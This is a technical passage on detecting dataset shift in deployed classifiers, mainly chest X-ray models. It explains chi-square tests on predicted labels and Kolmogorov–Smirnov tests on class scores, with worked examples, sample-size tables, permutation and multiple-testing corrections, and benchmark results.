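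*Mutational sources of trans-regulatory variation affecting gene expression in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* shows the same problem in real data. The study used measurements of one yeast strain at 146 positions on growth plates, with four populations at each. Because the strain was the same everywhere, comparing one position with the rest should have given a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. Instead, t-tests gave one in 25.3% of comparisons and a rank-based test in 13.7%, because populations at the same position resembled each other more than populations at different positions.

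The simplest remedy is to keep one image per patient, chosen by the same rule on both sides. This throws away some information, but the standard chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values remain usable. The alternative is a permutation test that keeps each exam together, as the mammography experiments in *Automatic dataset shift identification* did for their feature-based test:

1. Compute the test statistic for the real reference and window.
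2. Pool the exams from both samples and randomly divide them into two new groups with the original numbers of exams, moving all the images from an exam together.
3. Compute the statistic again for the new groups, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of these random divisions that give a statistic at least as large as the real one.

If patients often return for another exam, the operator should move all of a patient's exams together. Neither remedy deals with correlations between patients, such as those who come on the same day or share a scanner. Dolin and colleagues criticise a rival monitoring method because such correlations are common in healthcare, but the two-sample tests they recommend also assume independence within each window. Rabanser and colleagues left open the question of correlation between successive cases.

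### Rehearsing without a shift

An operator can find many of these problems before deployment by testing held-out cases against each other. The operator draws two random, non-overlapping samples in the sizes planned for the reference and the window, runs the complete test, records whether it gives an alarm, and repeats this with new samples. At the 0.05 level, about 5% of the repetitions should give an alarm. A rate from about 2% to 8% is consistent with that after 200 repetitions, and a rate from 3.6% to 6.4% after 1,000.

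Koch and colleagues ran this check and found false-alarm rates close to 5% for all their methods. *Automatic dataset shift identification* found the same for most of its datasets, but the output test gave slightly too many false alarms on mammograms. Correlation between the four images in each exam is probably a better explanation than the paper's, which is chance differences between small samples of an imbalanced problem, because a valid test already allows for such differences.

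The rehearsal has to sample cases the way they arrive in deployment. Koch and colleagues' test set contains 26,150 images, and their full dataset averages about four images per patient. A random draw of 500 test images would contain only about 14 pairs from the same patient, so the images would be nearly independent and the rehearsal would reveal no problem. In a real clinic, 500 consecutive images might come from only 125 patients. The operator should therefore sample patients and include all of each patient's images.

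The operator can also run the test on whole past weeks, which include the effects of shared scanners and busy days. If far more than 5% of apparently normal weeks give an alarm, the operator can set the threshold from the usual variation between weeks. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes a standard tool for this, the control chart, which plots a statistic over time with limits that mark its normal range. A control chart is designed to detect important changes as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate.

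Datasets assumed to be equivalent are also worth testing. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as a random split. Many of the most unusual images were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ they set to correct for multiple tests.

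Rabanser and colleagues judged the shift between the two parts of the dataset's official split harmless to the classifier. But an operator who used one part as the reference and the other as a trial window could get an alarm before deployment, and might waste days looking for a software fault.

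## Comparing predicted-label frequencies with a chi-square test

The operator counts the predicted labels in a table with one row for the reference sample, one row for the deployment window, and one column for each of the C classes. Rabanser and colleagues apply Pearson's chi-square test of homogeneity to this table. The null hypothesis is that both rows come from the same distribution over predicted classes.

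### The calculation

If the null hypothesis is true, the best estimate of each class's share comes from both samples together. The expected count in each cell is therefore:

E = row total × column total / total number of cases

The test statistic measures how far the observed counts, O, are from the expected ones:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E, summed over all 2 × C cells

The test divides by E because larger counts vary more by chance. A difference of 16 cases is large when the expected count is 54 but small when it is 1,376.

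If there is no shift and the expected counts are large enough, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average value is about C − 1. The degrees of freedom are the number of differences O − E that can vary freely. The two differences in each column are equal and opposite, and the differences in each row add up to zero, so C − 1 of them determine the rest.

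Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into three classes. The reference sample has 2,000 cases and the window has 500.

| | No finding | Other disease | Pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, observed | 1,400 | 400 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Window, observed | 320 | 110 | 70 | 500 |
| Reference, expected | 1,376 | 408 | 216 | 2,000 |
| Window, expected | 344 | 102 | 54 | 500 |
| Reference, (O − E)²/E | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.76 |
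| Window, (O − E)²/E | 1.67 | 0.63 | 4.74 | 7.04 |

For example, the two samples together contain 270 predictions of pneumonia, and the window holds a fifth of all the cases, so its expected count is 54. The six contributions add up to an X² of 8.80. With 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value is e^(−X²/2), or about 0.012. X² exceeds 5.99, the threshold at the 0.05 level, so the monitor raises an alarm.

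Comparing the window with expected counts of 350, 100 and 50 treats the reference frequencies as exact and ignores their sampling error. This easy mistake gives an X² of 11.57 and a p-value of 0.003, which overstates the evidence for a shift. With these sample sizes, it would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 9%. If the reference sample were only as large as the window, the rate would be about 22%.

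### Which class changed

Pneumonia contributes 5.93 of the total of 8.80, or about two thirds. "No finding" contributes 2.09 and "other disease" 0.78. The share of X-rays predicted to show pneumonia rose from 10% to 14%, a large increase for a class of that size, so the operator should examine the pneumonia predictions first.

The contributions don't show that only pneumonia changed. The share with no finding also fell, from 70% to 64%, though this is a small change relative to the size of that class. If the operator tests each of these two classes against everything else, both p-values are about 0.01. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a rise in one class always comes with a fall elsewhere, and the operator can't tell from the table alone which came first.

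### How many cases the test needs

With two classes, the chi-square test is equivalent to a comparison of two proportions, so the usual sample-size formula applies. For a test at the 0.05 level with 80% power and two samples of equal size, the number of cases needed in each sample is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the flag rates before and after the shift, and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for the 0.05 level and 80% power.

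Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 10% to 15%. With sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the flag rate rises only from 18% to 22%, because the classifier's errors shrink the change. The calculation is then:

n = (1.96 × 0.5657 + 0.842 × 0.5650)² / 0.04² = 2.51 / 0.0016 ≈ 1,570

The table compares this with a weaker classifier and with a test on true labels.

| Data tested | Rate before | Rate after | Cases needed in each sample |
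|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10% | 15% | 690 |
| Predictions, sensitivity and specificity 0.9 | 18% | 22% | 1,570 |
| Predictions, sensitivity and specificity 0.7 | 34% | 36% | 8,900 |

The weaker classifier needs almost six times as many cases as the better one, mostly because its flag rate moves half as far, which quadruples the sample size needed.

With a larger reference, the test needs a smaller window. If the reference is ten times as large as the window, the better classifier needs a window of about 840 cases and the weaker one about 4,900. At 1,000 X-rays a week, the first takes less than a week to collect and the second almost five weeks. An operator with a weak classifier should therefore consider getting true labels for a few hundred recent cases, which may be quicker than waiting for thousands of predictions.

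### Small expected counts

The chi-square distribution is only an approximation, and it can be poor when expected counts are small. Suppose the pneumonia clinic's classifier normally flags about 0.1% of X-rays. It flagged three of the 5,000 X-rays in the reference set and three of the 1,000 in this week's window. The expected count in the window is 1, X² is 4.8 and the p-value is 0.028, so the monitor would raise an alarm.

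Fisher's exact test avoids the chi-square approximation. It takes the total of six flags as fixed and computes the probability that at least three of them would fall in the window by chance, given that the window contains a sixth of the X-rays. That probability is 6.2%, so there should be no alarm at the 0.05 level.

Software may give a third result because some programs apply a continuity correction, which makes the test more conservative for a two-by-two table. The chi-square function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, applies it by default and gives a p-value of 0.10 here. An operator who compares results from different programs should check whether each one uses the correction.

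Textbooks give different minimums for the expected counts. Berrett and Samworth (2021), in *USP*, quote one textbook's rule that every expected count should be about 5 or more, and another's that every one should be at least 1, with no more than a fifth below 5. Their example, a survey of 300 people's marital status and education, satisfies the second rule but not the first. SciPy's documentation cites a stricter guideline that the observed and expected counts should all be at least 5.

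A large total sample doesn't guarantee an accurate false-alarm rate either, because a class can be so rare that its counts stay small. Berrett and Samworth show that at any sample size, some two-by-two tables have a false-alarm rate far from the intended level. They recommend a permutation test, in which the operator randomly reassigns the pooled predictions to the two samples and recomputes X². If the operator does this 999 times, the monitor raises an alarm when the original X² is among the 50 largest of the 1,000 values, with ties broken at random.

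This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for any sample size, as long as the cases are independent. It also works with any number of classes. SciPy's function has offered permutation p-values since version 1.15.

Exact and permutation tests don't make up for the limited information in small samples. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* describes 10,000 simulated comparisons of two groups of ten with a yes-or-no outcome. Only 31 values of the chi-square statistic were possible, and both the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test produced just a few distinct p-values. With so few p-values, a test that must keep its false-alarm rate below 5% often has a rate well below that, which reduces its power.

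Berrett and Samworth also propose a new statistic, USP. It leaves out the division by E, adds a correction term and takes its p-value from permutations. On the marital-status survey it gave a p-value of 0.001, compared with 0.0235 for Pearson's test. However, without the division, common classes have more influence. In the X-ray example, the squared difference in the window is 576 for "no finding" and 256 for pneumonia. If the monitor is mainly meant to detect a change in a rare disease, Pearson's statistic with a permutation p-value is probably the better choice.

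### Classes the classifier never predicts

If the classifier doesn't predict a class in either sample, that class's column has expected counts of zero, and the chi-square formula divides zero by zero. Deleting the column makes the calculation possible, but the test then covers only the remaining classes. A permutation test doesn't help, because there are no predictions of the missing class to rearrange.

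This can easily happen with a rare disease. If the operator has the scores, one remedy is to use a lower threshold for the monitor than for the clinic. For example, the monitor could count every X-ray with a pneumonia score above 0.1, while the clinic acts only on scores above 0.5. The chi-square test works the same way on these counts, as long as the monitor applies the same threshold to both samples.

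Lipton and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to merge the rare class with another class. This also raises small expected counts, but the choice of classes matters. In the X-ray example, merging "other disease" with pneumonia leaves a clear result, with a p-value of about 0.01. Merging "no finding" with pneumonia would be a bad choice because the fall in one largely cancels the rise in the other. The combined share changes only from 80% to 78%, and the p-value is 0.32.

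Before looking at the window, the operator should decide which classes to merge, based on the reference counts and the medical meaning of the classes. Trying several groupings and keeping the one with the smallest p-value would produce many more false alarms than the chosen significance level allows.

### Many classes and a change in one

X² includes chance variation from every class, so a change in one class is harder to detect when there are many classes. The next table shows this for the better classifier from the sample-size table, with 1,570 cases in each sample and one class's predicted share rising from 18% to 22%. The remaining predictions fall into one, nine or 99 classes, which all shrink in proportion. The table compares the power of the chi-square test with that of a separate test for each class, with the 0.05 level divided by the number of classes (the Bonferroni correction).

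| Number of classes | Power of one chi-square test | Power of separate tests to detect this change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 45% | 50% |
| 100 | 14% | 25% |

With two classes, the two separate tests are the same test, so the operator can run just one and needs no correction. With 100 classes, the single chi-square test would need about five times as many cases to regain 80% power.

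Separate tests are better when one class changes a lot, and they also show which class changed. The single test is better when many classes each change a little, because it combines evidence that would be too weak in any one class. If the operator cares mainly about one disease, it is best to choose that disease in advance and test it against all the others combined. This restores the 80% power whatever the number of classes, though the test may miss changes among the other classes.

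### Setting the threshold by simulation

A permutation test controls the false-alarm rate of one comparison, but a monitor makes many. A stream of 400 decisions contains eight non-overlapping windows of 50. If the operator tests each window at the 0.05 level, about a third of streams with no shift will produce at least one false alarm. Overlapping windows make this rate harder to calculate because their results are correlated. Simulation can account for both the number of tests and the correlation between them.

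*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to monitor language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. The monitor uses a chi-square statistic to compare the predicted labels in a window of 50 decisions with the reference frequencies. An extra "unseen" category collects labels missing from the reference. The monitor also adds 0.5 to the counts so that no category has an expected count of zero.

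These choices make the standard chi-square p-value unreliable. With 50 decisions and 16 options, the average count is about three, and the added halves change the statistic. Saeed and colleagues therefore simulated 200 streams without a shift and set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of them raised a false alarm. The 5% applies to a whole stream, which is more useful to an operator than a rate per window.

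On 50 new streams without a shift, the monitor gave false alarms in 6% with the smaller of two language models and 10% with the larger. Saeed and colleagues conclude that their simulated thresholds were somewhat optimistic. That may be right, since several of their other detectors also exceeded 5%, but the evidence is weak. The 10% figure represents five false alarms, and a monitor with a true rate of 5% would give five or more about 10% of the time. A threshold from 200 simulated streams is also imprecise, and its true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Simulations take little compute, so an operator can run several thousand, but their accuracy depends on the past decisions they draw on.

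The monitor detected a complete switch to different class proportions in 95% of streams with one model and 99% with the other, after about 36 decisions. These shifts were large, making some news topics 10 or 100 times as common as others. A window of 50 would have less than a 15% chance of detecting a rise in a flag rate from 18% to 22%, even with an unlimited reference sample.

### When to use predicted labels

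The predicted-label test is the right choice when the operator has only the predicted labels. A vendor's product may export only "flag" or "no flag", and an old archive may contain the classifier's decisions without its scores. The test also needs very little storage, because computing X² requires only a count for each class.

The chi-square test also suits questions about class proportions, such as whether a hospital's classifier is sending more patients for follow-up or whether a disease has become more common. A change in the scores that leaves every decision the same doesn't matter for the first question and may distract from the second. If the label-shift assumption is reasonable, the hospital can also use the new flag rate to estimate prevalence.

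The main disadvantage is that the test ignores the classifier's confidence. Suppose the window in the X-ray example had 350, 100 and 50 predictions, matching the reference proportions exactly, so X² was zero. Then a fault in the X-ray machine blurs the images, and every patient's highest score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 but still belongs to the same class. No predicted label changes, so X² stays at zero. If the scores are calibrated before and after the fault, the classifier's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 70%.

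## Comparing class scores with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

The class-score test can detect the blurred X-rays that leave every predicted label unchanged. For each class, it compares the scores in the deployment window with those in the reference sample. The classifier gave "no finding" a score above 0.8 on 70% of X-rays before the fault and on none afterwards. With a reference sample of 2,000 cases and a window of 500, this gap of 70 percentage points is about nine times the test's alarm threshold.

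### The largest gap between two samples

The empirical distribution function of a sample gives, for any value t, the share of its scores that are at or below t. With n reference scores and m window scores, the two functions are:

F(t) = (number of reference scores ≤ t) / n

G(t) = (number of window scores ≤ t) / m

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them at any t:

D = max |F(t) − G(t)|

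Both functions change only at observed scores, so checking the gap at those scores is enough. Suppose five reference X-rays have pneumonia scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and four recent ones have scores of 0.08, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90.

| t | F(t) | G(t) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
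| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

D is 0.55, because 80% of the reference scores but only 25% of the recent ones are at or below 0.30. If the clinic flagged every X-ray scoring above t, the flag rates in the two samples would be 1 − F(t) and 1 − G(t). D is therefore the largest difference in flag rate that any threshold could produce.

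### Critical values

If there is no shift and no two scores are equal, all 126 ways of interleaving five reference scores and four window scores are equally likely. *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary* (Cui, Li and Liu, 2025) describes a recursion that counts the interleavings in which the gap stays below a given value. Here the gap stays below 0.55 in 72 of the 126, so the p-value is 54/126, or 0.43, and even a gap of 0.55 is not unusual with only nine scores.

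For larger samples there is a simple approximation, which uses the effective sample size N = nm/(n + m):

p ≈ 2e^(−2ND²)

This is the first term of an infinite series. *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (2011) notes that the series is very close to its first term whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less. Setting p equal to the significance level α and solving for D gives the critical value:

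D = √(−½ ln(α/2)) / √N

At the 0.05 level this is 1.358/√N. With 2,000 reference cases and 500 window cases, N is 400 and the critical value is 0.068.

The approximation is less accurate in small samples. For samples of 100 and 80 and a gap of 0.12, Cui and colleagues give an exact p-value of 0.506, while the full series gives 0.544. Exact p-values can also be computed for large samples, but the number of orderings of 2,000 and 500 scores has more than 500 digits, which is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Viehmann, 2021) rewrites the recursion to avoid such numerical problems.

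When there are two classes and the only change is label shift, D equals the change in prevalence times the largest value of (sensitivity + specificity − 1) at any threshold, apart from sampling error. If prevalence rises from 10% to 15% and that largest value is 0.8, D is 0.04. This is below the critical value of 0.068, so the test would usually miss the outbreak. A chi-square test at the best threshold would need a difference in flag rates of only about 0.039 if the flag rate were near 20%.

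Because the class-score test examines every threshold, it can therefore be less powerful than the predicted-label test when the clinic's threshold happens to suit the shift. It is more powerful when the threshold is badly placed, as with a rare disease that the classifier never predicts, or when the classifier's confidence changes but the predicted labels don't. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, which covered many kinds of shift, the class-score test was clearly better overall.

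### One test for each class

A classifier with K classes produces K scores for each case, so the full procedure is:

1. Run the same version of the classifier on the reference sample and the window, and store all K scores for each case.
2. For each class, compute D from that class's scores in the two samples.
3. Convert each D into a p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K.

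In this example, a chest X-ray classifier has three classes, with the usual 2,000 and 500 cases:

| Class | D | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| Other disease | 0.041 | 0.51 |
| Pneumonia | 0.083 | 0.008 |

The threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The p-value for pneumonia is below it, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Without the division by K, the probability of at least one false alarm would be far above 5%, because each test adds another chance of one. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of K tests has a false-alarm probability of at most α/K, the probability of any false alarm is at most K × α/K = α.

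This argument holds however the tests are related. Here they are related because softmax scores add up to 1, so a rise in one forces a fall in others. Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction because less conservative ways of combining p-values usually require assumptions about dependence. When tests are strongly related, the correction is stricter than necessary. If ten scores always rose and fell together, the real false-alarm rate would be 0.5% instead of the intended 5%. With ten independent tests, it would be 4.9%, close to the intended rate. The correction does not account for dependence between cases, such as several images from one patient.

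The critical value rises slowly with the number of classes, K, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of K. The last column shows how much larger the effective sample size must be to bring the critical value back to 0.068.

| Scores tested | Critical D | Increase in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | none |
| 3 | 0.077 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 0.087 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 0.115 | 2.9 times |

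Even with 1,000 classes, collecting less than three times as many cases offsets the correction. But if a disease affects only one class's score and only 1% of patients, the gap in that score may stay well below 0.115. An operator who cares about a few particular diseases should choose the scores for those diseases in advance and divide α by the number of scores chosen.

### Two classes and multi-label classifiers

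With two classes, the softmax scores are s and 1 − s, so Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two scores always give the same D and p-value. The operator should therefore run only one test, at the full level α. Correcting for two tests would needlessly raise the critical value from 0.068 to 0.074.

With three or more classes, dropping one class's score can hide a shift, even though the remaining scores determine the dropped one. Suppose half the reference cases have scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for classes A, B and C, and the other half have 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. In the window, half the cases have 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the other half have 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Only the test on C detects this shift, because the distributions of the A scores and the B scores haven't changed, while the C scores have moved from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5, which gives a D of 0.5.

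A multi-label classifier predicts separately whether each disease is present, so it can report both pneumonia and a fracture on one X-ray. Its scores don't have to add up to 1, so no score is determined by the others, and a classifier for 14 diseases needs 14 tests. In the example, the critical D for each test is then 0.089. The predicted-label test needs more adjustment, because a patient predicted to have two diseases would appear in two columns of a single table. The operator has to make a separate present-or-absent table for each disease and correct for the number of tables.

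### Saturated and rounded scores

The standard p-values assume that no two scores are equal, but ties are common because databases round scores and confident networks produce scores stored as exactly 0 or 1. The operator should compute the gap only after counting all the scores tied at a value. Otherwise, a program that steps through 2,500 identical scores, with the reference cases first, would report a D of 1 instead of 0.

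Even with D computed correctly, the standard p-value is too large when there are many ties. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level but reduces the test's power. Suppose the stored score for a rare disease is 1 on 1% of the reference X-rays and 0 on the rest, and the share scoring 1 rises to 3% in the window. D is 0.02, and the standard p-value is over 0.99. A chi-square test on the same scores gives a p-value of 0.0007.

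A permutation test solves this problem because it compares D with the values D takes when the same scores, ties included, are randomly split into two samples. In the rare-disease example, it gives a p-value of about 0.002. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) notes that the test also works with small samples. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) notes that it is exact, whereas the usual large-sample threshold can be poor.

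The number of permutations must be large enough for p-values to fall below the corrected threshold. With 100 classes, a class's p-value must be below 0.0005 to raise an alarm, but 999 permutations can't produce a p-value below 0.001. The monitor would therefore never raise an alarm, however much the patient population changed.

Adding a little random noise to break the ties makes the standard p-values accurate again, but it doesn't recover the lost power. Storing scores at full precision is better. For a two-class classifier that nearly always scores "healthy" close to 1, the operator should store the pneumonia score, because computers represent numbers near 0 more finely than numbers near 1. Single precision, a common storage format, rounds 0.99999999 to 1 but keeps 0.00000001 distinct from 0.

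### Rescaling and recalibration

D depends only on the order of the pooled scores, so squaring all nine scores in the first example, or taking their logarithms, would leave D at 0.55. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) states the general rule that applying the same monotonic transformation to both samples does not affect the test. Recalibrating a two-class classifier therefore does not affect the test if the recalibration preserves the order of the scores.

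Recalibrating a multi-class softmax is different because each new score depends on all the old ones. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, this is the same as taking the square root of each score and rescaling them to add up to 1. The table shows how temperature scaling can reverse the order of two X-rays.

| | Scores for A, B and C before | Score for A after |
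|---|---|---|
| First X-ray | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Second X-ray | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.42 |

The second X-ray has the higher A score before recalibration but the lower one afterwards. Recalibration can therefore raise or lower D, which can create or remove an alarm. The test stays valid if both samples are recalibrated in the same way, so the operator has to recompute the reference scores after any recalibration.

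### Other ways to combine the scores

Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with α/K, the next smallest with α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Its first step is the Bonferroni test, so both methods raise an alarm in the same cases, but Holm's can identify more of the classes that changed. In the three-class example, Bonferroni identifies only pneumonia, while Holm's method also compares the p-value of 0.020 for "no finding" with 0.05/2 and counts that class as changed.

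A permutation test on the largest D replaces the correction. The operator repeatedly reassigns cases at random to the two samples, keeping each case's K scores together, and records the largest of the K gaps each time. The monitor raises an alarm if the observed largest gap is among the top 5%. This method accounts for the relationship between the scores, so the critical value is lower when they are strongly related. If all the scores rose and fell together, the critical value for ten classes would be 0.068 instead of 0.087. The method also needs only one p-value, so 999 permutations are enough for any number of classes. However, a gap of 0.02 in a saturated rare-disease score will rarely be the largest, even when it is strong evidence of a shift for that disease, so such a score needs its own test.

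Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole score vectors in a single test. It uses a kernel, a function that gives two cases a similarity near 1 if their scores are close and near 0 if they are far apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference, plus the average within the window, minus twice the average between them. It should be near zero if both samples come from the same distribution. A permutation test gives the p-value.

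Unlike separate tests, MMD can detect changes in how class scores occur together, but it doesn't show which class changed. It also compares every pair of cases, which means about three million pairs for 2,500 cases. Rabanser and colleagues therefore limited their kernel tests to 1,000 deployment cases. The distances MMD uses also depend on the scale of the scores. If a rare disease's scores rise from 0.001 to 0.01, the distance hardly changes, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D can be close to 1. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests are more practical for routine monitoring, and they also detected more shifts than MMD on the same scores in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments.

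### Testing only the top score

Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, avoided multiple testing by testing only the confidence, which is the score of the predicted class. They had described the method in a 2018 preprint, the same year Lipton and colleagues published theirs. The test treats the reference distribution as exactly known, so its critical value depends only on the window size.

That shortcut was reasonable in their experiments because the reference contained 50,000 images and the largest window for most tests was 1,000. At a nominal 1% level, sampling error in the reference raises the false-alarm rate only to about 1.1%. With 2,000 reference cases and 500 window cases, the shortcut would raise a nominal 5% rate to about 10%, so smaller clinics should use the two-sample version.

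Sun and Lampert tested five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They showed why a monitor should examine batches instead of single images. When the networks received photographs of animals from ten new classes, their confidence distributions changed so little that no test on a single confidence value could have a detection rate more than 20 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

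They then compared KS(conf) with simpler batch tests, using batches of 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The new data included the animal photographs, frames from videos, and images from a "frozen" camera that sent the same image repeatedly. KS(conf) had an average detection rate of 100% in every situation. A test for a fall in mean confidence detected none of the bobcat-only batches, because the networks were more confident about bobcats than about ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers excluded a chi-square test on the predicted labels because it gave far too many false alarms. With 1,000 classes and at most 1,000 images per batch, the expected counts were too small for its standard p-values to be reliable.

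The networks reacted very differently to camera faults. Detecting a moderate blur reliably required batches of 30 images with two networks, but 300 with NASNetAlarge, the most accurate network. When the images were entirely random black and white pixels, NASNetAlarge was more confident than on real photographs and labeled every image "window screen". A batch of 50 was enough to detect this, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to rises in confidence as well as falls.

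Sun and Lampert say that overconfidence does not harm their test and that recalibration does not affect it. This is true when recalibration applies an increasing function to the confidence itself, but temperature scaling can change the order of the top scores, as the two X-rays in the recalibration example show.

More seriously, the confidence doesn't show which class the classifier predicted. If the share of pneumonia predictions rises from 10% to 40% and the classifier is as confident about them as about the others, the distribution of the top score stays the same. KS(conf) would then miss a large outbreak that either of the main tests could detect. It is most useful with hundreds of classes, or when a product exports only the predicted label and its confidence. In that case, the operator can run it alongside the predicted-label test, each at half the significance level.

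### A simulation with four breast-cancer sites

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (December 2025) applies the class-score test to a two-class model that uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a patient's breast tumour. Its simulation runs one test on the score for the positive class, with p-values from 1,000 permutations and a significance level of 0.05.

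The data came from four sources, used as simulated clinical sites. The reference contained 235 cases, but only 11 and 14 came from the two smallest sites, so permutation p-values were a sensible choice. The paper also gives repeated testing and correlation over time as reasons for using them. An ordinary permutation test solves neither problem, because it controls the false-alarm rate of only one comparison and assumes that the cases are exchangeable.

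The researchers created drift by inserting random values into the series of scores. They tested 27 combinations of drift strength, drift duration and window size, and ran 500 simulations. They compared one central monitor for all sites with separate monitors at each site, using four ways of choosing a reference for the separate monitors. The F1 score in the table combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1.

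| Monitor and reference | Drifted batches detected | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central monitor, all sites' reference cases | 55% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Site monitors, all sites' reference cases | 90% | 35% | 0.72 |
| Site monitors, own reference cases | 86% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Site monitors, first batch after deployment | 66% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Site monitors, adaptive reference | 82% | 21% | 0.74 |

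The adaptive reference starts with cases from all sites and gradually adds a site's own recent scores while there is no alarm. It was the best option for sites without reference cases of their own. The best site monitors beat the central one by 10.3 percentage points in F1 score, mostly because pooling all four sites dilutes drift at any one of them.

False alarms matter at least as much to an operator. All the site monitors exceeded the intended false-alarm rate of 5%, and the rate was 35% when a site's scores were compared with a reference drawn from all sites. Many of those alarms probably detected real, permanent differences between sites, but the simulation counted them as errors because nobody had inserted drift. Comparing each site's scores with its own reference reduced the rate to 14%, which would still be too high for a weekly monitor.

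Results also varied widely between sites and runs. The simulation can help an operator choose a reference, but because the researchers altered the scores directly, it can't show whether a new scanner or a change in patients would alter the scores enough to detect.

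## How the tests compared with other detectors, and why

The main evidence for monitoring class scores rather than some other summary of the images is a 2019 benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues. They gave 14 detectors the same shifted images and counted how often each raised an alarm. The class-score test came first or a close second at every window size. Later studies found situations in which other detectors do better, and some of those studies also help explain the 2019 result.

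### The 2019 benchmark

The benchmark used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes. Rabanser and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on 50,000 MNIST images and another on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They randomly divided the remaining 20,000 images in each dataset into a reference sample and a pool of deployment cases. They altered only the deployment cases, drew windows of 10 to 10,000 cases from the pool and tested each window at the 0.05 level. They repeated this with four more random divisions.

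There were ten types of shift:

- Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (three types)
- small, medium or large image changes, which combined rotation, sideways movement and zooming (three types)
- adversarial changes, which are slight alterations computed to make the classifier err
- class thinning, the removal of some or all images of one class
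- class thinning together with medium changes to half of the images
- a window with images of only one class, some of them with medium changes

For most types, the researchers altered 10%, 50% or all of the images. With class thinning, they removed those shares of one class.

Most of the rival detectors first reduced each image to 32 numbers. Principal components analysis (PCA) uses the directions in which the images vary most, while a random projection uses random directions. An autoencoder is a network built to compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. Rabanser and colleagues used one trained autoencoder and one with random weights. To compare the resulting numbers, they used either Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests with a Bonferroni correction or MMD with a permutation test. They ran MMD only on windows of up to 1,000 cases.

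The domain classifier was another ResNet-18, trained on half of the data. A binomial test then checked whether the classifier's accuracy on the other half differed from 50%.

The table gives the share of shifts that the main detectors found at four window sizes, averaged over both collections and all ten types.

| Data compared | Test | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
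| Class scores | KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Predicted labels | chi-square | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Raw pixels | KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| PCA | KS | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Trained autoencoder | KS | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
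| Class scores | MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | not run |

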